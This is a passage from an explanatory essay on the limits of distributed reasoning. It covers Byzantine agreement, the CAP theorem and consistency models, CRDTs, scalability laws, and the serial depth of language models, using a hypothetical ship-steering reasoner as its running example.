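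Randomness helps more. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* describes a protocol with signed messages that tolerates any minority of corrupt nodes. However many nodes there are, it takes 10 rounds on average, or 16 if the attacker can choose which nodes to corrupt as the protocol runs. A system can use fewer messages by letting a small, randomly chosen committee decide, as the Algorand blockchain does. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019) notes that this works only if an attacker can't retract messages that a node sent before it was corrupted. If the attacker can retract them, the number of messages must grow with the square of the number of faults, even in randomized protocols. Ducros, Loss and Rambaud (2026), in *Strong Efficiency Lower Bounds for Byzantine Agreement*, call such an attacker "arguably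 unrealistic". It seems more plausible if the attacker controls the mind's network as well as some of its modules.

The overhead of a guarantee is mostly manageable, especially within one building. The requirement that fewer than a third of the modules be corrupt is harder to avoid, and the proofs give no reason to expect a real mind to meet it.

### When the sound parts are wrong together

These theorems don't guarantee that what the nodes agree on is true. If a broken sensor falsely reports water in the tanker's hold, a perfect protocol ensures that all 100 modules accept the report. Lamport and colleagues say their own solution guarantees only that all processors use the same input, and they recommend several separate input devices for anything important.

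The same weakness affects reasoning. The limit of 33 faulty modules applies whatever the cause of the faults. If all 100 modules run copies of one program, a flaw in it makes them all fail on the same input, and one security hole can give an attacker control of all of them. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among three copies of it will fail just as often. With three programs that fail independently, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

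Engineers have tried to get that independence through N-version programming, in which different people write separate versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

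Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent. On some inputs eight failed at once, which is the most faulty nodes that a system of 27 can tolerate under the 3*f* + 1 rule.

Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. All the programmers worked from the same specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about programs with separately written specifications, but parts of one mind would often share instructions in this way.

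In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the results. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test. Out of a million inputs, the number on which at least two programs failed was:

| Language | Expected if independent | Observed |
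|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

Changing the language made almost no difference to the observed number. Joint failures were still rare, at about one input in 2,400, so voting among different programs is still quite useful. But multiplying the programs' separate failure rates would greatly overestimate the reliability of voting. A reasoner built from several companies' models would have the same problem, and the problem would be worse for one built from 100 copies of a single model.

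### Learning from workers that may be corrupt

Using more varied parts makes shared errors less likely, but it also makes corrupt parts harder to recognize. This tradeoff is easiest to see when a mind is learning. In a common form of distributed training, each worker processes some of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change each model parameter needs. A server averages the gradients, updates the model and sends it back.

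One corrupt worker can control the average gradient. Suppose 99 sound workers all report 1 for some parameter. If the hundredth reports −199, the average is −1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. A worker that knows or can guess the others' gradients can produce any average. A chip that miscalculates without raising an error can do similar damage.

The server can instead use a more robust rule, such as Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017. If *f* of the *n* workers may be corrupt, the server adds up the squared distances from each gradient to the *n* − *f* − 2 closest others and keeps the gradient with the smallest total. Krum requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, so 100 workers can include 48 corrupt ones. That is more than the 33 allowed by the agreement theorem because Krum assumes a trustworthy server that sends every worker the same model. If the server itself might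 be corrupt, the workers have to agree among themselves on each update, and the earlier bounds apply again.

Krum's guarantee also assumes that sound workers draw their data from the same source, so that their gradients cluster together. Even then, a corrupt worker can stay near the edge of the cluster and push the model slightly in one direction at every step. And because the server keeps only one gradient, it loses most of the benefit of having 100 workers.

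The problem is harder when workers have different data. Suppose 90 workers report 0 and ten report 10. The ten may be corrupt, and then the right update is 0. Or they may be sound workers with the only records of ships in Arctic ice, and then the right update is the average of all 100, which is 1. The server receives the same numbers either way, so whatever rule it uses, its answer is off by at least half a unit in one of the two cases. Krum would choose 0, so the ice records would have no effect on the update. A longer run doesn't help if the ten keep differing from the rest in the same way.

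A mind that can move its data around can give the Arctic records to several workers and compare their gradients, which should match if the workers run the same computation. A group of hospitals with confidential records may not be able to do this. With ten corrupt workers, the mind would have to give each batch of data to 21 workers to guarantee that most of them are uncorrupted, which would take 21 times the computation.

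## Consistency, availability and the degrees of unity between them

Suppose every site works and only the network has failed. Under Paxos, a group of sites that has lost contact with the majority can't decide anything, so part of the tanker reasoner might sit idle for days while a repair ship looks for the broken cable. The obvious alternative is to let each part keep working with the information it has and sort out the differences later. Database researchers have proved what a system gives up by doing this. There are several levels of loss between a single shared memory and a set of unrelated ones.

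### One write and one read across a broken cable

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) defined the three terms exactly and proved the conjecture. Engineers call the result the CAP theorem, after the initials.

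- Consistency means linearizability. All operations fit into one order in which each seems to happen at a single instant, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns the written value or a later one.
- Availability means that every request received by a working node gets a response. The definition sets no time limit.
- Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

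Let Amsterdam and Sydney each keep a copy of the ship's course, which starts as "sail on".

1. The cable breaks, and the network loses every message between the two sites.
2. An operator asks Amsterdam to change the course to "port". Availability requires Amsterdam to make the change and confirm it, although it hears nothing from Sydney.
3. Afterwards, another operator asks Sydney for the course. Sydney must answer too. It has received exactly what it would have received if nobody had changed anything, so it answers "sail on".
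4. The read began after the write had finished, so linearizability requires the answer "port".

No site has crashed or lied, and neither can avoid the error by reasoning better. Gilbert and Lynch prove that the same result holds even when nodes have timers and each message arrives within a known time or not at all.

Timers do help while the cable works. Without them, an always-available system can give a wrong answer even if every message eventually arrives, because the messages may not arrive until after step 3. With timers, Sydney can ask a central node for the latest value and use its own copy only when a reply is overdue. If messages take at most 200 milliseconds and processing takes 10, Sydney waits up to 410 milliseconds. Such a system is linearizable as long as no messages are lost. Gilbert and Lynch also show how to limit the damage after a failure, so that once messages have flowed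 without loss for a fixed period, every later read takes account of all writes that finished before that period.

### Why "pick any two" misleads

Under the CAP theorem, a system can be both consistent and available while the network works, but must give up one of the two during a partition. This summary is better than the popular version, in which designers pick any two of consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, objects that designers can't decline partition tolerance, because it is an assumption about what the network may do. A system built on the assumption that cables never break may do anything when one does.

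The theorem's definition of availability is also odd. Gilbert and Lynch count a system as unavailable if one isolated site out of five refuses requests, even if the other four serve almost everyone, so Paxos is unavailable by their definition. A system that takes a week to answer every question counts as available, and so does one whose nodes all shut themselves down during a partition, because only working nodes have to respond.

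Kleppmann finds a further problem in the proof. If every partition eventually ends, Sydney can wait for the repair and then answer correctly, which satisfies a definition of availability with no time limit. The proof therefore works only if a partition can last forever. But if one does, even eventual consistency is impossible, because the copies can never become equal. Read literally, the theorem gives no reason to prefer weak consistency to strong. Kleppmann does find a difference when he considers only runs in which every message eventually arrives. In those runs, a system that always answers can guarantee eventual consistency but not linearizability.

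In *Deconstructing the 'CAP theorem' for CM and DevOps*, Burgess goes further and denies that CAP is a theorem, arguing that its terms are too vague to prove anything about. This criticism applies to the slogan but not to Gilbert and Lynch, who define consistency, availability and partition tolerance. None of these objections frees the ship from choosing between consistency and availability, because a partition that outlasts the time the ship has left forces the same choice as a permanent one. But they do suggest, as Kleppmann argues, that it is more useful to ask how long each operation must wait when messages are slow.

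### The price when nothing is broken

The database researcher Daniel Abadi summarized that question in the acronym PACELC. If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). In *Hazelcast and the Mythical PA/EC System*, Abadi calls the first trade-off "a very rare corner case", because partitions have become unusual. The second applies constantly, to every copy of every record.

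The limit on how fast a consistent memory can be goes back to *PRAM*, in which Jonathan Sandberg and Richard Lipton (1988) proposed a computer memory that was faster than its rivals because it could become inconsistent. *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (Attiya and Welch, 1994) states the limit precisely. If a shared memory is to behave as though all operations happened in one order, the longest read time plus the longest write time must be at least *d*, the message delay.

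The proof uses two entries in the shared memory, one for each half of the tanker reasoner, both starting at 0. A half that wants the helm sets its own entry to 1, then reads the other's entry and takes the helm if it finds 0. Suppose both halves start at the same moment, and a write and a read together take less than *d*. Then both finish before any message arrives, so each finds 0 and takes the helm. But in any single order of these four operations, one write comes after the other. The half that made the later write reads after both writes, so it should have found 1.

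For sites on opposite sides of the Earth, the message delay *d* is at least 67 milliseconds through a vacuum and about 100 through fibre. A designer can choose which operations wait. In one of Attiya and Welch's algorithms, reads are instant because each site reads its own copy, but a write takes *d* because it waits until all the copies have changed. In another, writes are instant and reads take *d*. Over fibre, a mind that reads its memory nine times for every write would wait an average of 10 milliseconds per operation with the first algorithm and 90 with the second. A mind that writes much more often than it reads would wait less with the second. *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency* (2016) extends such results to systems whose nodes may crash and whose messages have no maximum delay.

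The trade-off can also be gradual. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) derives a numerical relation between inconsistency, unavailability and latency, with CAP as a special case. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (2023) gives an example in which a sensor feeds a second processor, which feeds an actuator with a deadline. If each must use the latest data, the actuator may miss its deadline while it waits for the network. If the program allows a processor to use data 10 milliseconds old, the messages have 10 more milliseconds to arrive.

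### Four levels of shared memory

The bound applies to memories that present a single order of events, but there are weaker kinds. Computer scientists rank memories by consistency model, the rule for which orders of reads and writes the nodes may observe. Linearizability, the strictest of the four main models, requires a single order that matches real time. Sequential consistency also requires a single order, which must respect the sequence of operations at each node but needn't match real time. Causal consistency requires only that every node see an effect after its causes. Eventual consistency requires only that the copies become equal some time after updates stop.

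Four short histories separate them:

- Late news: Amsterdam finishes changing the course to "port". A second later Sydney reads the course and gets "sail on".
- Crossed claims: each half claims the helm, then reads the other's entry and finds 0.
- Effect without cause: Amsterdam records a crack in the hull. Sydney reads the record and books a dry dock. Toronto reads the booking, then reads the hull record and finds no crack.
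- Lasting split: Amsterdam writes "port" while Sydney writes "sail on". All writing then stops and every message arrives, but each site goes on reading its own value forever.

| History | Linearizable | Sequential | Causal | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late news | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Crossed claims | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Effect without cause | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
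| Lasting split | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

Sequential consistency allows Sydney's stale read because all the operations still fit a single order, with Sydney's read placed before Amsterdam's write. Parts that communicate only through the shared memory could never detect that the read actually happened after the write. They could detect it if they had another channel. For example, a camera on the bridge might show Sydney the ship turning towards port while Sydney's own memory still held the instruction "sail on".

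Linearizability, which rules out stale reads, takes longer than sequential consistency when clocks are imperfect, but needs no more time when they are perfect. If message delays vary by up to *u*, Attiya and Welch prove that in the worst case a linearizable write takes at least *u*/2 and a read at least *u*/4. Later work raised the bound for reads to *u*/2. Neither operation can then be instant, whereas sequential consistency lets one of them be. The extra time, like common knowledge, depends on how unpredictable the delay is. On a cable whose delay is always between 125 and 126 milliseconds, the bound is only half a millisecond for each operation. Kleppmann notes that on real networks the longest delay, *d*, is usually far greater than the shortest, so *u* is nearly as large as *d*.

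The last row of the table shows that the ranking isn't a strict order. Causal consistency by itself lets two sites disagree forever about events that did not cause one another, so designers usually also require the copies to converge.

### The strongest level that never waits

At the causal level, a site answers every read from its own copy and confirms every write at once, without waiting for the network. Each message lists the earlier writes it depends on, and a site that receives a message too early holds it back until those writes arrive. Toronto would therefore not show the dry-dock booking until it had the report of the crack, so its copy might be out of date but would still make sense.

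Several proofs indicate that a system can't guarantee much more than causal consistency without waiting. Kleppmann cites results that causal consistency with convergence is the strongest model in which the time each operation takes doesn't depend on message delay. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) describes a proof by Mahajan and colleagues about real-time causal consistency, a slightly stronger form that also never orders events against real time. They showed that a system can enforce this form, but nothing stronger, while always remaining available and converging. Hellerstein reaches the same conclusion by a different route, but only for stronger rules that don't themselves consult real time. Causal consistency has several subtly different variants, so it is safest to say that some form of it is the limit.

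A large mind needn't use the same level of consistency throughout. Kleppmann mentions a database, COPS, that is linearizable within each data centre and causally consistent between them. A mind built this way would have a single memory at each site, and each site would receive updates from the others with causes before their effects.

Such a mind would never be fully up to date with itself. Burgess points out that a system can't be globally consistent if it changes faster than information can reach all its parts. For antipodal sites linked by laser, the limit is about 15 changes a second. If each site records a new observation every millisecond, the other is always missing the latest 67. Eventual consistency guarantees nothing about this lag, because it requires copies to match only after updates stop, and a working mind never stops updating. The backlog grows during a partition, so after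 a week without a cable, each half of the tanker reasoner would have a week of experience that the other lacked.

### Tasks that need no coordination

Whether an outdated memory matters depends on how a program uses it. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, compare two tasks that look almost the same. In the first, several machines search for deadlocks, in which jobs wait for one another in a circle. Each machine has a record of some of the waiting relations and sends it to the rest. Any machine that finds a circle can announce a deadlock immediately, because no information it receives later can break the circle. In the second task, the machines search for garbage, meaning stored objects that the running program can no longer reach. A machine with no record of a path to an object can't safely delete it until it has heard from all the other machines, because any of them may hold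 the missing links.

The first task is monotone, meaning that new information can add conclusions but never remove any. In symbols, a program *P* is monotone if *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*) whenever *S* ⊆ *T*. According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotone. "Consistent" here means that the final output is the same however the network delays and reorders messages.

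One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because a monotone program collects the same conclusions in any order. The other requires distinguishing coordination from ordinary data transfer. Ameloot and colleagues, who proved the theorem, counted messages as coordination if the machines must send them even when one machine already has all the data. For example, a garbage collector with every link in its own memory must still check with the other machines for more. The rest of the argument resembles the proof of CAP. Suppose a machine that holds *S* outputs *P*(*S*) without contacting the others. It will also output *P*(*S*) if other machines hold more facts but their messages are slow. It can't retract that output, so *P*(*S*) must also be part of the right answer for the larger set. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, prove the theorem in a model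 of distributed computation instead of database queries.

Hellerstein and Alvaro observe that the programs that stay available during a partition are exactly those that are free of coordination, so the theorem identifies the programs that CAP doesn't restrict. Avoiding coordination also helps when there is no partition. They cite measurements in which leading multiprocessor databases spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while Anna, a database designed to avoid it, ran more than a hundred times faster.

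Hellerstein's newer version covers tasks with several acceptable outputs, and it shows that the need for coordination depends on what an output commits the system to. Suppose three voters each choose *a* or *b*. After two ballots for *a*, a machine can announce the winner without waiting for the third. After one ballot for each option, it can announce "no winner yet", since a later result only adds to this. But if every announcement has to be final, the machine must close the polls before reporting that nobody won, because a third ballot would contradict that report. Hellerstein calls such a step a commitment because it rules out a possibility that nothing remaining can replace. For the tanker, coordination is needed to report "the hull has no crack", but not to report "we have found no crack so far".

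A system can also do more tasks without coordination when its parts know where information is kept. If every report about the hull goes to Amsterdam by rule, Amsterdam can conclude from its own files that nobody has reported a crack.

### Memories that merge

Programmers can build monotone behaviour into the memory. A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a record whose state only grows, together with a rule for merging any two copies. The simplest is a set, which two sites merge by taking the union. The order of the merges doesn't affect the result, and repeating one changes nothing, so copies that have received the same updates are in the same state.

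A designer can handle deletion by adding a second growing set, which lists the deleted items. Amazon used this approach for its shopping cart. Servers can receive additions and deletions in any order and still end with the same cart. Checkout does depend on order, because additions that arrive later are lost. In a later design, the customer's browser attaches a list of all earlier updates to the checkout request. The server then waits only until it has processed the updates on that list.

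Merging guarantees that the copies will eventually agree, but it doesn't guarantee what a reader sees before then. The cart shows the added items minus the deleted ones, so items can disappear as a site learns of deletions. Until then, the site may show an item that another site has already removed. The list of deletions also grows without limit unless all the sites agree on which entries they can discard, which they can do in the background.

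### What different mental functions would need

These results are about programs and databases, and applying them to a mind is an inference. It assumes that the mind's parts share beliefs and plans by reading and writing records, as the tanker reasoner does. One of the few attempts to make the connection is *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, a blog post by scijones, who works on the Soar software architecture for general intelligence. The post treats eventual consistency of knowledge as a requirement for a swarm to count as one mind, and suggests that a hivemind could splinter, act quickly and repair its differences later.

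Eventual consistency seems too weak a test of unity, since two rival shipping firms that copy the same public database would pass it. The suggestion is more useful as a description of what a mind would lose by splintering, but the loss varies with what the mind is doing. The levels in this table are inferred from the theorems, and nobody has tested them on an actual distributed mind.

| Function | Weakest level that seems sufficient | Can a cut-off site continue? |
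|---|---|---|
| Accumulating evidence | Eventual consistency, with records that merge | Yes |
| Revising a belief | Causal consistency with convergence | Yes, provisionally |
| Remembering one's own acts | Each process sees its own earlier writes | Yes, if the process stays at its site |
| Spending a shared budget | Coordination, or shares fixed in advance | Only within its share |
| Making an irrevocable choice | Consensus, or one site that owns the choice | Only the majority or the owner |

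Accumulating evidence is the easiest case. If Amsterdam and Sydney each keep a set of hull reports, they can take the union whenever the cable works. But the mind has to store the reports themselves, not just a running total. Suppose a report should triple the odds that the hull has a crack, and it reaches Sydney twice, once directly and once through Toronto. If Sydney updates its odds at each arrival, it will multiply them by nine instead of three. Keeping the reports in a set prevents this, because adding a second copy doesn't change the set.

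A mind's conclusions from its evidence aren't monotone, because a new report can make a crack less likely, so revising a belief needs more care. Suppose Amsterdam finds that the crack was a shadow in a photograph, withdraws the report and cancels the divers. If Toronto hears of the cancellation but not the withdrawal, it may hire the divers again. Causal consistency prevents this by ensuring that Toronto sees the withdrawal before the cancellation that depends on it. It doesn't settle what happens when two sites revise the same belief at the same time. Many databases keep the version with the later timestamp, which gives every site the same belief but discards one revision. A mind would probably do better to keep both and note the conflict. Before a site can conclude for good that no objection remains, it has to ask every other site, as the garbage collector does.

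A mind that can't remember its own acts may repeat them. If a process in Amsterdam orders fuel and then checks Sydney's copy of the records, it may find no order and place another. The "read your writes" guarantee prevents this, and it is weaker than causal consistency. Hellerstein's analysis confirms an earlier finding that the guarantee holds during a network partition only if each process keeps using a copy that already contains its earlier writes. A line of thought that moved from Amsterdam to Sydney would have to bring its recent memories with it or wait for them to arrive.

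That guarantee covers what each part has done, which may not be what the mind as a whole means by "I". If Amsterdam asks whether *we* have taken the helm, it needs to know what Sydney did a moment ago, and it can't always know that without waiting, as the crossed claims show. At the causal level, each half would have a reliable memory of its own past and a delayed account of the other's. A loss of unity might be most apparent from the inside here, though the theorems have no bearing on what such a mind would experience.

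Money is harder still. Suppose the reasoner has $100,000 for repairs, and each half sees the full amount and spends $60,000. Their records will merge perfectly, and both halves will then agree that they have overspent by $20,000. Database researchers call the underlying fault a lost update, in which two sites read the same old value and each writes a new one without accounting for the other. Hellerstein shows that no system can both rule out lost updates and keep every site answering during a partition. Attiya and Welch prove a related result for shared queues, where a site can add an item instantly, but removing one can take at least a full message delay, even with perfect clocks, because otherwise two sites could remove the same item. By analogy, any part of a mind could propose a task without waiting, but would have to wait to be sure that it alone had taken the task on.

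The reasoner could avoid most of the waiting by giving each half $50,000 in advance. Each half could then spend its share even with the cable down, but neither could make a $60,000 repair without a transfer, although the mind as a whole could afford it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a different approach that online shops often take. The shops sell without checking the stock everywhere, and if they run out, they send the customer an apology and a coupon. This costs them little when mistakes are rare and easy to put right.

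Some mistakes can't be undone. If the reasoner pumps the tanker's oil into the sea to keep the ship afloat, merging records later won't bring the oil back. A choice like this needs either consensus or a single owner. Hellerstein notes that an owner can commit without consulting anyone, even during a partition, just as each voter can cast a ballot alone. If Amsterdam owns the decision about the oil, Sydney can never contradict it, but nobody can decide if Amsterdam crashes, whereas consensus lets any majority of the sites decide.

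Either way, the mind can limit the waiting to a few decisions. Hellerstein's analysis explains why databases often put one agreed log of commands in front of many copies of the data. Once the sites agree on the log, each copy can carry out the commands in order without further coordination. The tanker reasoner could keep such a log only for irrevocable acts, with each entry taking about a quarter of a second, and let its evidence and memories spread without waiting for agreement. A site cut off from the majority would still have to leave the oil in the tanks until contact returned, even if it were the only one that could see the ship sinking.

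## How far thinking can be divided: Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws

Even if the cable never breaks and every site agrees on every order, more hardware may not make the tanker reasoner think faster. Some steps in planning a voyage need the results of earlier steps, so they have to wait however many processors are free. Computer scientists have several formulas for how much this waiting limits the gain from adding processors. These can give very different results for the same machine because they are based on different assumptions about the task.

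### A thousand workers on one voyage plan

Suppose a plan takes one worker 100 hours. Five of those hours go to steps that only one worker at a time can do. The other 95 go to work that divides evenly, such as checking the weather on thousands of possible routes. The serial fraction, the share of the task that workers can't divide, is 5%. A thousand workers finish the divisible part in under six minutes, but the whole plan still takes them about 5.1 hours. They are 19.6 times as fast as one worker.

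In general, let *p* be the share of the task that divides and *s* the number of workers. If one worker needs one unit of time, *s* workers need 1 − *p* for the serial part and *p*/*s* for the rest. The speedup is

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. As *s* grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 20 in this example. If only half the task can be divided, the speedup can't exceed 2, as Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Their teams of AI agents often fell short of the speedup given by Amdahl's law.

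In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people with a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem. Suppose the thousand workers also take 100 hours, with five hours of serial work and 95 hours in which all of them are busy. One worker would need 5 + 95 × 1,000 = 95,005 hours to produce the same plan, so the speedup is 950. Gustafson's law is

*S* = (1 − *p*) + *ps* = *s* − (1 − *p*)(*s* − 1).

The two laws are consistent, because *p* is a share of the single worker's time in Amdahl's law and of the large team's time in Gustafson's. In the larger plan, the five serial hours are about 0.005% of the 95,005 hours a single worker would need. With that fraction, Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of about 950.

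Amdahl's figure of 19.6 applies if the ship is taking on water and needs the original plan sooner, while Gustafson's 950 applies if it sails in 100 hours and the owners want the best plan they can get by then. But Gustafson's figure assumes that the serial part doesn't grow with the problem and that the extra work is worth doing. Checking a million more routes might barely improve the plan.

### When more workers slow the work down

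Neither law includes the cost of communication. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added it in his Universal Scalability Law:

*S* = *s*/(1 + *α*(*s* − 1) + *βs*(*s* − 1)).

Here *α* measures the time workers lose queueing for something that only one can use at once, and *β* measures the time they lose keeping each worker consistent with every other. If *β* is zero and *α* is 1 − *p*, the formula reduces to Amdahl's. If *β* is above zero, the speedup peaks when *s* is about √((1 − *α*)/*β*) and falls as *s* increases further. The table uses *p* = 0.95, *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.0001.

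| Workers | Amdahl | Gustafson | Gunther |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 92.2 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, a thousand workers do slightly worse than ten, and 10,000 are slower than one alone. Engineers find *α* and *β* by fitting the formula to measurements of a particular system, so the law doesn't prove that every large mind must slow down. The steep decline comes from assuming that every worker has to stay up to date with every other. A mind that let most of its records merge in the background could avoid much of that slowdown.

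### The longest chain of steps

Few tasks consist of one strictly serial part and one that divides perfectly. A more general method is to list every step and the earlier results it needs. The work *W* is the total number of steps, and the span *D* is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the one before. If every step takes one unit of time, *s* workers need at least the larger of *W*/*s* and *D*. They never need more than *W*/*s* + *D*, provided no worker idles while a step is ready and messages take no time.

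The upper limit holds because, at any moment, either all the workers are busy or some are idle. They can all be busy for a total time of at most *W*/*s*. Some are idle only when the others are already doing every step that is ready. Each time this happens, the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter, so it can happen at most *D* times.

If a plan has a million steps and a span (its longest chain of dependent steps) of 1,000, a hundred workers need between 10,000 and 11,000 units of time, and 10,000 workers need between 1,000 and 1,100. A million workers still need 1,000. The reasoner can keep message delays out of the longest chain by running the whole chain at one site.

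### Work that can reach the answer in time

These formulas allow any number of workers, but only so many fit close enough to contribute before a deadline. Suppose an answer is due in *T* seconds. A step that happens *t* seconds before the deadline can affect the answer only if it happens within a distance *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The events that meet this condition make up the answer's past light cone. If each cubic metre of machine can perform at most *k* steps per second, the number of steps that can bear on the answer is at most

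∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *k* · (4/3)π(*ct*)<sup>3</sup> d*t* = (π/3)*kc*<sup>3</sup>*T*<sup>4</sup>.

Doubling the time therefore allows at most 16 times as many useful steps. The time needed for a task of *W* steps grows at least as fast as the fourth root of *W*, even if every step could run in parallel. Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, trace this bound to a three-page note by Fisher, and Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, lists it among the fundamental limits of computing. If the question starts where the answer is due, the maximum number of useful steps is eight times smaller, because a signal from the question must also have time to reach each step.

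The fourth-power limit is loose because it assumes that hardware fills all the space light can cross. Once the light cone covers a whole machine of fixed size, the number of steps grows only in proportion to time. Heat lowers the limit further. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) finds that the sustained rate of computation in a region grows at most as √(*AV*), where *A* is its surface area and *V* its volume. Reaching that rate requires reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Otherwise the rate grows only as *A*. For a machine as wide as the deadline allows, useful work therefore grows at most as *T*<sup>3.5</sup> with reversible computing and *T*<sup>3</sup> without it.

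Faster parts also make signal delays longer relative to the time each step takes. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes a hypothetical laptop, 10 centimetres across, that computes as fast as physics permits. Each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine.

### Whether some problems are inherently serial

How much this matters to a mind depends on how long its chains of dependent steps have to be. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra people mostly wait. They argue that many important problems resemble the hard puzzle, and that AI will need more serial computation to solve them.

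Complexity theory defines this idea exactly. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the input size *n*. A problem in P counts as efficiently parallel if a number of processors that also grows as a power of *n* can solve it in time that grows only as a power of log *n*, and as inherently serial otherwise.

The P-complete problems are the best candidates for inherently serial problems. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates given its inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order. Any problem in P can be quickly translated, in parallel, into a circuit value problem, so a fast parallel method for circuits would yield one for everything in P. Most theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues state it as an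 assumption. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026) still described a similar claim, that modest amounts of extra hardware can't generally make chains of serial steps much shorter, as something complexity theorists believe.

A problem can be "inherently serial" and still allow a large parallel speedup. A method that always reduced *n* steps to √*n* would turn a million steps into a thousand, and the problem would still count as inherently serial. The label also describes the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

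Their evidence is strongest for simulating physics, because an arrangement of colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer. It is weaker for mathematical questions. There they rely partly on the resemblance between school arithmetic problems and circuits, but a school problem may need only a few dependent steps.

Even if every problem in P were proved to be efficiently parallel, the light-cone limit would still restrict how much a very large mind could gain, because the definition of "efficiently parallel" ignores the distance between processors.

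### How deep a language model can think

Researchers can count serial steps more exactly in language models than in other reasoners. A standard model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, making one pass through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break this pass into operations on at most two numbers and find the longest chain of operations that must run in order. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is 11,662 steps per token. To reason through a longer chain, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Over 100,000 tokens, the bound rises to about 1.2 billion steps.

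Widening such a model hardly lengthens the chain. For a standard design with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *N* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

*L* × (4 log<sub>2</sub> *d* + log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Doubling the width adds only four steps per layer, because a machine can add up a list of numbers in pairs, and a list twice as long needs just one more round. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among models that reason in writing and have public weights, they found none deeper than 17,000 steps, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They also report a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Developers have mostly obtained longer chains of thought by letting models write more.

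Other designs could think in longer chains without writing. DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising many tokens at once over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 steps if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. But these are upper limits, and a model may not make good use of the steps available to it. Liu and colleagues proved that one class of diffusion models can't solve an inherently serial problem even with infinitely many passes. Their theorem covers answers of fixed size, so it may not apply to a model that writes long texts.

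### One long attempt or many short ones

A model with a fixed budget can use it for one long line of reasoning or for several independent attempts followed by a vote or a check. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task that should favour the long line. The model gets a shuffled list of the links in two separate paths and must find which of two endpoints connects to a given start. In their simplified model of reasoning, which looks up one point's neighbours at a time, a path of *L* links takes at most *L* − 1 lookups. An attempt limited to (*L* − 2)/2 lookups is no better than a coin flip. When they tested real language models, voting among attempts that were too short didn't help.

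They then added forks and dead ends. On a maze with five stages, a search that picks randomly among unvisited points has one chance in 768 of following the shortest path, and each further stage divides that chance by four. Small models trained to write only shortest paths almost never succeeded, while models trained on full searches, including the wrong turns, solved every maze. Running more attempts became worthwhile once each attempt was long enough to succeed fairly often.

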